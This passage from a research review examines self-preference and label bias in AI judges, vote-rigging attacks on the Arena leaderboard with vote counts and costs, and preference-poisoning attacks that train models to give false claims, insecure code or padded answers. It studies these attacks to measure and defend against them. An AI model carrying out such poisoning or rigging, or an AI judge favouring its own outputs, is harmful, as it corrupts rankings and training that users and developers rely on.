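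This is a less clear case of prejudice than the literary one, since a reviewer might have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran. Leysen and colleagues answer that their reviewers had the whole paper and lowered the rating without checking any code or data. The wording may also have lowered the rating, because the authors took responsibility for the content in every other statement describing AI use, but not in the one saying that AI had done everything.

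The little evidence on company names comes from automated judges. Leysen and colleagues also named the AI agent in some versions. One reviewer, a model called Jev that gives a probability for each possible rating, took off an average of 0.73 points for ChatGPT and about 0.3 for Claude or Gemini. Two of the other three reviewers in this part of the test also penalised ChatGPT significantly in at least one setting. However, the researchers compared each name with a statement that no AI was used, not directly with the other names. Earlier work by Saraf and colleagues found that Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them, whichever model had written the text. With Popov's own texts, judges showed no consistent preference for their own brand. Company names clearly can change an automated judge's scores, but the direction seems to depend on the judge, the document and the task, so a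 platform would have to test its own set-up.

Labels can bias a judge even when they name no company. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) told ten models only that the work they were judging was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Marks were 0.43 points higher under the first label on a seven-point scale. The true source made almost no difference. The judge's own work averaged 4.92 under the first label and 4.50 under the second, and other models' work averaged 4.91 and 4.48. Most judges gave higher marks with the "your own" label than with no label, and lower marks with the "another language model" label.

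### Separating self-preference from real quality

A judge may also favour its own answers when they are unlabelled. This is harder to measure, because researchers can change the name on a text but not who wrote it. Chen, Wei and colleagues argued that a strong model that often picks its own answer may be right to do so.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, deal with this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 real questions from American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without knowing who had written them. The measure of self-preference for an answer is:

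average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own judge

A lower rank number is better, so a positive result means that the judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. All the judges can reward an excellent answer, so its quality cancels out.

On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions too high by this measure. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed its own answers at about 1.7 out of 8, while the study's averages imply that the other judges placed them at about 4.7. The weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, put its own answer above a competitor's only 19% of the time, but it still ranked its answers about a third of a position higher than the other judges did. Counting only wins would miss this bias. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first nearly every time, but the other judges placed them at about 2.0, so it could not have moved them up by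 much more than one position. Its score of 0.97 may therefore understate how strongly it favours itself.

This method treats the other judges' average as the fair rank, and Ansari and colleagues did not yet have doctors' ratings to check it against. The average may occasionally be wrong because a model is the only judge to identify its own answer as medically correct, but that seems unlikely to explain why all eight models favoured their own answers, including those with the weakest answers.

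The same reasoning applies to *family preference*, a judge's tendency to favour answers from related models by the same developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of openly available models on 194 prompts. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no judge marked its own answers. An obvious measure of bias is how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the others. But suppose that judge *j* supports family *c* at a rate of

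P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where *b* is the family's general strength with all judges and γ is the extra support from this particular judge. With four families, the obvious measure works out as 4/3 × (b + γ), so a strong family's judge looks biased even when it isn't. Comparing the judge's support for its family with the other judges' support for the same family gives 4/3 × γ, and the strength drops out.

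| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Bias by the obvious measure | Bias with the family held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +6 points | +3 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16 points | +8 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +6 points | +8 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 points | +8 points |

Qwen's and Yi's judges give answers from their own model families the same extra support. The obvious measure makes Qwen's judge look badly biased and Yi's perfectly fair because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The average bias of 6.7 points remained after Awuni and colleagues accounted for answer length, and on a subset of pairs it did not shrink when they controlled for human raters' verdicts.

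Another way to remove the effect of quality is to compare only answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two AI models score other models' answers and treated two answers as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point out of 10. They then counted how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that contained none of its answers. Many of the more capable models were more biased, so choosing the strongest model as judge doesn't prevent the bias. The method's weakness is that AI models also decide which answers are equal. Human experts agreed with those decisions about 80% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

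### Why two studies disagree about hiding names

Chae and colleagues also tested their judges without labels, and self-preference disappeared. Seven of the ten judges gave their own work higher marks on average, and Kimi K2.6 scored its own more than a point higher, but nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's work highly too. After the researchers adjusted for each model's quality and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points out of 7. With labels, as described above, there was a clear bias, so hiding names appears to remove it completely.

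Ansari and colleagues compared rankings on 200 of their medical questions with the models' names hidden and shown. Self-preference was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, which suggests that hiding names does little to reduce self-preference and may even increase it slightly.

Both studies adjusted for quality, so something else must explain their different results. The most important difference is what the judges read. Chae and colleagues wanted to remove every trace of style, so instead of writing anything, each model picked 20 requirements for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and the judges marked the selection. Ansari and colleagues' judges read full medical answers, with each model's usual phrasing, layout and way of arguing. If a judge favours text that resembles its own, that preference could affect its marks for the medical answers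 much more than its marks for the selections.

Awuni and colleagues have some direct evidence for this explanation. They found that judges gave each word or part of a word in their own family's answers about twice the probability as in other answers, meaning the text was more predictable to them. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. Judges therefore seem to favor their own family's answers partly because the text is familiar, which doesn't require knowing who wrote it. The result is a correlation, though, and a smaller family preference remained after the adjustment.

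The labels differed as well. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, while a judge in the medical study saw the names of all eight models and would have to connect one of them with itself. Ansari and colleagues' measure would also miss any effect that a name had on all judges alike. If the name Claude Opus 5 made every judge rank its answer higher by the same amount, the difference between Claude's own judge and the others would not change. Their result therefore shows that the names did not increase self-preference, but the names may still have affected the ranking.

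For their labelled test, Chae and colleagues chose work that a judge had already marked about equally, which leaves more room for a label to affect the result. When they repeated the test on full research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall mark by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, a much smaller share of the scale than in the earlier test. Even in that test, they had first rewritten all the proposals in one style.

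Popov's second study helps to decide between the two because it used ordinary prose and varied both the text and the name. When the filename was neutral, OpenAI's judge scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Google's scored its own 0.55 higher, while Anthropic's scored its own 0.28 lower. Labelling those texts with the judge's own brand instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points for the OpenAI and Anthropic judges and 0.16 for Google's. So for ordinary written answers, the medical study is probably the better guide, and most of a judge's self-preference comes from the text. Chae and colleagues' result is mainly a reason for caution about systems that tell a model it is marking its own work, such as when an assistant reviews its own draft.

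### What blind rating can and cannot fix

Blind rating removes the effect of the displayed name. If human raters can't tell whose answer they are reading, neither the modest penalty for AI authors nor any dislike of a particular company affects their ratings. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated advice without knowing who had written it, and gave the AI's answers marks as good as the experts' or better. For automated judges, a platform can remove names, filenames and statements about AI use with little effort. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could still require authors to disclose their use of AI, but not pass the statement on to an AI reviewer.

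Hiding an author's name does less to prevent bias if raters can guess it, as determined voters on public sites often can. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions officers read unlabelled essays, half of them written by AI, and most could partly tell which were which. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple program identified the right model out of ten 51% of the time, even though the models only selected sentences from a list, which gives far fewer clues than a full answer.

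Raters also form beliefs about the author even without a label. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) includes a new analysis of 230 people who rated poems without being told the author, then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. According to its full title, when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. They may believe this because they already like the work, in which case the belief doesn't bias the rating. If the belief comes first, a wrong guess can lower an answer's rating as much as a wrong label would.

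Blind rating also can't correct a judge's preference for familiar text, because a judge can have that preference without knowing who wrote the answer. A better remedy is to change who judges. A platform can leave out each model's verdicts on its own answers, which in the medical study would move GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth place to fifth. Because of family preference, it should also leave out verdicts from closely related models and draw its judges from several developers. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of their pairwise results. Yang and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% but left most of it in place.

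A company can rarely hide its name in its own app, but it can compare its thumbs-down rate before and after a public controversy, provided the model and the mix of questions have stayed the same. A sudden jump would suggest that people are reacting to the company. The comparison would not reveal a dislike that was there all along, so the company would need an experiment with different names to find it.

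## How many hostile votes change a public ranking

Blind rating protects a public ranking only while voters can't tell which model wrote each answer. Several teams have estimated how many false votes it takes to change the ranking once voters can tell. In simulations on old voting data, a few hundred votes usually moved a leading model by one place, and about three thousand moved a model from fifth place to first. Almost all of this research concerns a single website.

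### Arena in 2026

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later called itself LMArena. The site picks the two models for each blind vote at random, but some appear more often than others. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and Zhao and colleagues note that it also shows new models more often.

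Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the main ranking, which covers text, has more than 5 million votes and that the site has about 300 models. The rankings for code and web search have around 100,000 votes each.

A high place on these lists is worth money. Arena sells detailed evaluations, based on visitors' feedback, to AI developers and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

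Outsiders also bet on the ranking. On the betting site Polymarket, a market on whether one company would hold first place at noon on 31 December 2025 drew 1,727 traders and about $1 million in volume, according to Polymarket Explorer, which also lists a June 2026 market settled by Arena's ranking. Such a bet depends on the order at one moment, so someone rigging it would need to keep a company in first place for only a few minutes, whereas the company itself would want to stay there for months.

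### Why hidden names don't stay hidden

Language models differ recognisably in how long they write, how they lay out an answer and which words they overuse. Arena's list of models is public, and anyone can learn the style of most of them by using them elsewhere. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested 22 models and found that simple software could identify most of them with more than 95% accuracy on suitable questions. Arena discards votes where an answer names its own model, but the differences in style remain.

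Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested their software on answers that three models had given on Arena itself. It identified the right model for 161 of 180 answers to questions that were not in its training data. Fleisig and colleagues used quicker but less accurate methods. These were right more than 80% of the time for models that anyone can download, but only around 40% to 50% of the time for models available only through the developer's service. The title of *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) suggests that image generators have the same weakness.

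### Votes and interactions

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* then estimated how much an attacker could change a ranking this way. The researchers started with about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models and added a simulated attacker who recognises the target model 95% of the time. The attacker votes for or against the target whenever it seems to appear and skips all other pairs. The researchers counted the attacker's votes and *interactions*, meaning all the pairs the attacker had to call up, including those skipped. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

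| Model | Change of place | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Of the eight possible one-place moves within the top five, six took fewer than 1,000 votes. The hardest was pushing GPT-4o down from third. It already had 77,509 votes, the most of the five, so each false vote changed its record less. ChatGPT-4o had only 14,514, and the 557 votes that moved it out of first place made up about 4% of its new total. Models at the bottom of the table had even fewer votes and were easier to move. Raising the last-placed model four places took 381 votes, while raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet as far took 3,127.

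The attacker needs more interactions than votes because they can't choose which models appear. If the site draws two models from 129 with equal chances, a given model appears in 2 out of 129 pairs, or about one in 65. Multiplying 3,127 votes by 65 gives about 203,000 pairs, very close to the simulated figure. This helps the site detect the attack, because it is unusual for a visitor to call up 65 pairs and vote on only one.

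The vote counts in the table may also be too low. An attacker who is wrong 5% of the time would mistake another model for the target in about 10,000 of the 206,000 pairs, roughly three times as often as the target actually appeared. The reported totals are about what the target's actual appearances alone would produce, so they seem to leave out the votes cast by mistake.

Each vote on a new model can take far fewer interactions. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran 100 questions through the live site and found that two related models, which their developer released two days later, had written a fifth of the answers. Each therefore appeared in about one pair in five. A company that knows its own launch date could vote for its model at that stage, when each vote would take about 5 interactions instead of 65 and the model has few honest votes to outweigh.

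Voting a rival down is harder than voting one's own model up because a rival's answers are harder to recognise, even though pushing the leader into second place took fewer votes than lifting the second-placed model into first. A developer knows what its model was trained on, can keep a record of everything the model writes, and can even build a hidden mark into the text. A hostile rater who dislikes a company has none of these advantages and has to identify the model by its style.

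### Votes on other models' contests

An attacker who votes only on the target wastes 64 pairs out of 65. Min and colleagues pointed out that the other 64 can be useful as well, because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the strengths together. The best fit is the one where every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

wins of i = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × P(i beats j)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of contests between models *i* and *j*. A false vote against one model lowers that model's wins, and its strength has to fall until the two sides of the equation match again. Any model just below it may then rank above it.

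Suppose models A and B have never been compared directly, but each has been compared with model C 100 times. A won 60 times and B won 61. On the Elo scale, this puts A 70 points above C and B 78 points above C, so B ranks above A. If someone then casts two false votes for C over B, B's record becomes 61 wins in 102 and its lead over C drops to 69 points. A now ranks above B, though neither false vote involved A. On a real leaderboard, where nearly every model has been compared with many others, the effects spread further. For instance, if the false votes raise C's rating, A's old wins over C count for more.

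Min and colleagues tested this on the same 1.7 million votes. Their simulated attacker saw 20,000 new pairs and knew every model's name. Voting only when the target model appeared raised it by about four places on average, and voting on every pair raised it by about ten. In one test, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any of the new pairs. When other people cast 100,000 honest votes over the same period, the target lost only about one place of its gain.

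The gain of ten places may reflect only a small change in score, because the target in several of these tests started in 92nd place, where a small change can move a model past several others. Voting on every pair also gives the site more suspect votes to examine. With 129 models, the target appears in only about 310 of 20,000 pairs, so an attacker who votes only on those pairs casts about 310 false votes, while one who uses every pair casts 20,000 votes chosen to serve the attack.

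A voter who wants to help one model can mark down the models ranked near it. The developers of those models would then see losses unrelated to their models' answers, even if nobody has anything against them.

### First places that depend on two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched several sets of results for the smallest group of contests whose removal would change first place. Removing just two votes was enough in a sample of 57,477 that Arena had released.

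| Results | Removals that change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena sample, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena sample, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Arena's image-understanding sample | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena's web search sample | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

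The first and second models in the top row were both versions of GPT-4. The two decisive votes were defeats of the second-placed version by models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets carry great weight in a Bradley-Terry fit, because the pull of a single vote depends on how surprising it is:

pull on the winner's strength = 1 − predicted chance of that win

If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win pulls its strength up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, which is 19 times as much. One false vote for a very weak model can therefore undo many sincere votes for a strong one.

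The researchers arrived at the 0.003% figure by searching all the votes for the two whose removal mattered most. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, so the figure doesn't measure the size of an attack. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games also changes the top team, although nobody votes on who wins a game. A first place this fragile mainly shows that the top two are almost level, and it would be fragile even if every voter were honest. MT-bench held up better, and Huang and colleagues suspect that its carefully designed questions and expert judges are the reason, though it also ranks only six models.

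Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied changes closer to those an attacker could make. In the same Arena sample, reversing three well-chosen votes or adding nine changed which model ranked first. The same number of changes chosen at random would have had almost no effect. An attacker would also need the site to show the right pairs of models, so casting those nine votes could take many more interactions.

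A stricter test required the lower model to finish ahead by more than the margin of error, which took 13 times as many changes on average. In the Arena sample, it still took only 26 to 39 added votes to pass this test at the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place. Publishing a margin of error and treating close models as tied is an easy precaution, and Arena already has a ranking that does this, but it doesn't make a small sample safe from manipulation.

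A ranking can change just as much without any bad votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Arena sample, 28 others changed rank, one of them by ten places, and five of the top ten changed. Arena makes this kind of decision whenever it retires a model.

Zhao and colleagues used the same release to compare random votes with votes from an attacker promoting one model. Random votes, at 10% of the total, had moved two of three models by five places. When the attacker cast the same share, the model in 21st place rose to 17th, the one in 36th rose to 29th, and the one in 39th rose by about ten places. With 1% of the votes, the attacker raised two of the models by two or three places, while the third fell by two. A jump of five places in the middle of a crowded ranking is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, since random votes can move a model as far.

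### What the simulations leave out

In most of these simulations, the site accepted every false vote. The real site has always had some protection, including bot detection software, a daily limit on votes from each IP address and a filter for unusual voting patterns. In early 2025, Arena was also adding logins and more bot checks.

The only test on the live site suggests that Arena's bot checks weren't enough on their own. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit their 100 questions and vote on the answers, and it got past the checks. The program always voted "tie" to avoid distorting the ranking. The attacks above require far more than 100 votes, so the test doesn't show whether Arena would have noticed several thousand. It also doesn't show how well the checks Arena has added since then work.

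With no defences in place, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* put the price of an attack at about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises models. In general, the cost is:

cost = accounts × price of an account + interactions × price of an interaction + cost of the software

With a limit of 100 interactions per account, for example, lifting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first would have taken 2,060 accounts. A ban on repeated questions raises the estimated cost of each interaction to $2.20, because the attacker must prepare the software for every new question. Lifting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first would then cost about $453,000, and pushing ChatGPT-4o out of first place would cost about $77,000. These figures are probably too high, since the software that Min and colleagues built also recognised answers to unfamiliar questions.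 A large AI developer could easily pay this much, though few angry users would.

Arena's text ranking has also grown, and now has about three times as many votes as the simulations used. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed rises roughly in line with the number of votes in the ranking, so the 557 votes would become about 1,600 and the 3,127 about 9,200. If 300 models were drawn equally often, each would appear in one of every 150 pairs, and the larger attack would need about 1.4 million interactions. The true increase may be smaller, because the ranking also covers more than twice as many models, and the average number of votes per model has risen only from about 13,000 to about 17,000. A newly released model starts with no votes, however large the ranking is.

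Smaller rankings are easier to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues worked with a released set of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models, about the size of today's code and search rankings. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes were often enough to raise a model two or three places, and 10,000 raised some models by as many as 20. Every model below second place could move up at least one place. Second through fourth place were the hardest to change. The easiest models to promote were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

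They also found that voters can manipulate a ranking without casting false votes. Voters can ask only about subjects or languages in which their favourite model does well, and then sincerely choose the better answer. Adding up to 10,000 such votes raised models by as many as 15 places, and 500 were enough to move some of them. The voters don't need to recognise their favourite, because it will tend to win those contests anyway. A filter for dishonest votes won't catch these, but a site can reduce their effect by giving each subject a fixed weight.

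Companies that enter models can also raise their own model's rank by adding copies of an unrelated model that it usually beats and that does better against its competitors. In the same data, they could gain up to 15 places this way, and up to 45 when they combined it with favourable questions. Fleisig and colleagues tried a scoring formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from extra entries from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. A simpler defence is to refuse large numbers of similar models.

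### Whether anyone has done it

Arena's operators said in a note printed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (January 2025) that they were "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". No confirmed case of vote-rigging on Arena seems to have become public since.

That is some evidence that large, clumsy attacks are rare, because Arena examines voting patterns and outside researchers study the data it releases. It is much weaker evidence that careful attacks are rare, because researchers found that an attacker who follows the published ranking on most votes is hard to tell from an ordinary visitor. The note is also nearly two years old, and first place on Arena has become more valuable since then.

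People exploit similar rules when enough is at stake. Fleisig and colleagues explain that a Bradley-Terry ranking behaves much like the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below them. The Pacific state of Kiribati has used the Borda count in some of its elections, and they cite research that documented insincere voting there, as well as candidates who stood to help someone else.

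No one outside the company knows how Arena would cope with a serious attack. Fleisig and colleagues did not tamper with the live rankings, for ethical reasons, and a proper test would need Arena's permission and a way to remove the false votes afterwards.

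## What happens when distorted feedback trains a model

If a developer trains an assistant on false votes, its answers can change for every user, including people who never rate anything. Malicious users can distort the ratings by voting in bad faith, and an organiser can distort them by choosing which honest rater judges which answer. Both methods have worked in experiments on small models. Strain on paid raters might also shift their judgement, but this is a hypothesis with no data to support it yet.

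### From a rating to a changed answer

When raters pick answer A over answer B 60% of the time, the reward model scores A higher by 0.41, as explained earlier. How far this moves the assistant depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for straying from its starting point. If training works perfectly, the result is:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(score difference / λ)

With λ = 0.1, an assistant that at first gives A and B equally often gives B less than 2% of the time after training. If a hostile tenth of the raters always vote against A, as in the earlier leaderboard example, A's share of the votes falls by six percentage points to 54%, and its score advantage falls to 0.16. The trained assistant then gives B, the worse answer, 17% of the time, about ten times as often as it would without the false votes. Real training only approximates this ideal, so the figures illustrate how a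 small distortion can grow and are not a forecast.

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the assistant's probability of writing the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A related method, KTO, uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers. With either method, a false rating still makes the wrong answer more likely.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that training on human feedback makes a bad habit, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, more common when answers showing it are over-represented among the high-scoring answers that the untrained model already produces. Training amplifies a bias already in the scores rather than creating one. The growth also depends on how evenly split the untrained model's replies were between answers with and without the habit. A score bonus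 that lifts an answer from 50% of replies to 77% lifts one that started at 1% only to about 3%. In their experiments, such biases in the scores were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

Some hostile ratings should do less harm in training than on a leaderboard. When a company compares answers from its own models, a user who dislikes the company and marks down every answer lowers all the scores but mostly leaves their order unchanged. The ratings become a problem when the dislike affects some answers more than others, for instance if the user spares answers that criticise the company.

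As on a leaderboard, collecting more ratings doesn't remove an error that many raters share. Developers usually test a reward model on ratings they kept out of training, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same raters supplied both sets, a model that has learned their bias will pass.

Honest users can also share an error. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude and found that users rated conversations favourably even when the conversations risked weakening their judgement. It warns that training on such ratings could reward the wrong behaviour. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

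### Votes from malicious users

The early experiments gave the attacker a choice of which ratings to falsify. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, reversed 5% of the labels in a large set of safety comparisons and used the result to train LLaMA-7B, a small language model. Their aim was to make its answers longer, which costs customers more when a company charges by length. They followed the change through each stage:

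| | Clean ratings | 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 50.2% |
| Average answer length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 63 | 86 |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% |

When the researchers selected the labels carefully, the altered model wrote a longer answer than the clean one for 73% of prompts. When they instead drew labels at random from pairs in which the shorter answer had won, the figure was only 57%, and the damage was more visible, with harmful answers rising to 13.7%.

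In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) needed still fewer labels. In their most extreme case, reversing 0.3% of them promoted or demoted the chosen target nearly every time, and the existing defences they tried made little difference. In many of their other tests, the attack needed between 1% and 10%. These results assume an attacker who can look through at least part of the dataset and pick the most useful labels to reverse, whereas a hired rater sees only the pairs they are given.

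Later theoretical work treats reversing existing labels and adding new comparisons as separate attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds comparisons may need to add many. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that in a simplified form of DPO, each reversed label shifts the training step by a fixed amount, regardless of what the model has learned so far. The direction of the shift depends on the two answers being compared, so honest ratings of unrelated answers may do little to cancel it.

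An ordinary user has much less power than any of these attackers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines what one such user could achieve. The attacker writes prompts and votes on the replies but can't edit them, so the model has to produce a false claim before the attacker can reward it. The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, with some checks on Qwen 2.5-7B. Both are openly available and have about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, 10% from the attacker and the rest from an existing collection of ordinary feedback.

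The researchers first measured an upper bound on the attack's effect by putting finished false examples directly into the training data, which no user could do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of written answers. These rates are not estimates of what a user could do, but they show that this kind of training can change what a model states as fact as well as its tone.

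With only a user's prompts and votes, the results were weaker and depended heavily on the test:

| What the votes rewarded | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about invented animals | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model had chosen the claims about invented animals 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. The multiple-choice questions about animals had only two options, so the 51% after the attack is about chance. The rise from 5% is large, but it means the model had become unsure, not that it believed the claim. When the researchers asked an open question, the model went back to its original answer. False claims appeared in 16% of written answers only when the attacker's examples made up half of a set of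 10,000.

The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in the model's own writing. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write both the secure and the insecure version, so training only had to make the insecure one more likely, whereas the invented animals were new to it. Shapira and colleagues' result fits this explanation, since training has little to amplify when a model almost never gives an answer.

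Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of false examples mattered more than their share. When they mixed 100 false examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Every honest vote on a model in a leaderboard helps to outweigh a false one, but in training, a thousand honest ratings of cookery questions may do nothing to correct a false claim about the stock market. The attacker could be the only person rating a subject that few others ask about. On a popular subject, honest ratings of the same claim should do more to counteract the false ones, but the experiment didn't test that.

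The attack could require relatively few interactions. The researchers got GPT-5 to produce the unwanted text in 43% of attempts, and at that rate 100 examples would take about 230 prompts. By comparison, the leaderboard attack that lifted a model from fifth place to first took about 206,000 interactions. However, the researchers never trained GPT-5 on the votes, and the comparison assumes that a company would use every vote. Even for the small models, they generated the voting records with a program instead of collecting them from a live product.

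The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues' figures suggest that DPO and KTO had different effects in the test about invented animals, although they describe the effects as comparable. With DPO, the figures were 11% in multiple choice and 5% in written answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap. The researchers corrupted 10% of the pairs in a DPO training set to make models speak badly of AI when the subject came up. The models learned to prefer the hostile answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts. Testing only which of two answers a model prefers could therefore overestimate the damage. A general knowledge test could miss it, since Zephyr's score on such a test barely changed.

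### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whether paid raters might distort training without meaning to. Some people who label data for AI companies spend their days on descriptions of abuse, violence and self-harm, often for low pay and with little support. The two researchers hypothesize that sustained strain changes which replies a rater prefers, but they have no data from preference raters, and the numbers in their calculations are illustrative.

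Their starting point is that a rater may judge the same pair of replies differently in different states, such as rested or distressed. If p(s) is the chance of preferring reply A in state s, the reward model learns from the average:

overall preference for A = sum over states of (share of ratings made in state s × p(s))

Suppose reply A only comforts a distressed user, while reply B also suggests where to get help. Rested raters are evenly split, but strained raters choose A 65% of the time. If a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, the overall preference for A is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%, which gives A a score advantage of 0.12. With λ = 0.1 again, perfect training would raise A from half of the assistant's replies to 77%.

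Raters' passing moods should average out, but months of strain across a workforce would not. The strain could come from ranking answers to prompts about a crisis, or carry over from content moderation if the same people do both jobs. Most public evidence of psychological harm concerns moderators, and public sources rarely show whether those moderators also rank AI answers.

The hypothesis makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's liking for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing material, and only companies with records of individual raters can test it. The others concern finished models:

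- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and near normal on factual ones.
- Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should offer more validation for each suggestion that the user seek help or try something practical.
- On prompts where it is unclear whether to refuse or to give support, affected models should refuse less.

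Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot with 200 prompts and three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model saved at successive stages of training. The pilot would show whether their measures can detect this style, but not what caused it. A company might have trained for warmth on purpose, or the style could come from the model's earlier training text. Testing the cause would require rater records or an experiment that varies raters' working conditions.

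The direction of the effect is also a guess. An exhausted rater might also pick the shorter reply, or click without reading. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) offers some evidence for the last possibility. Three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear rise for two of the three, and their agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. They seem to have been paying little attention. In a pairwise vote with the answers in random positions, pressing the same button repeatedly would add mostly random error, which more ratings can reduce, and wouldn't teach a model to be more comforting.

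If the effect is real, replacing human raters with an automated judge may not end it, because a judge that has already learned the comforting style could reward it in other models. GPT-4o, for example, supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training, so the pilot might detect a style that passed from one model to another with no human rater involved at that stage.

### Honest raters and a biased schedule

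An organiser can also distort a score even when every rater is honest and rested. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studied an organiser who decides only who judges what. The organiser can't change anyone's judgement, give one person extra work or alter the demographic mix.

Their example has two raters, Alice and Bob, who each have time to judge one answer. One answer is about health and the other about politics. Suppose their past ratings suggest these chances of calling an answer unsafe:

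| | Health answer | Politics answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | 20% |
| Bob | 30% | 60% |

If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, the expected number of "unsafe" labels is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If they swap, it rises to 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Each person still judges one answer and each answer still gets one judgement, so an audit that counts participation does not detect the swap.

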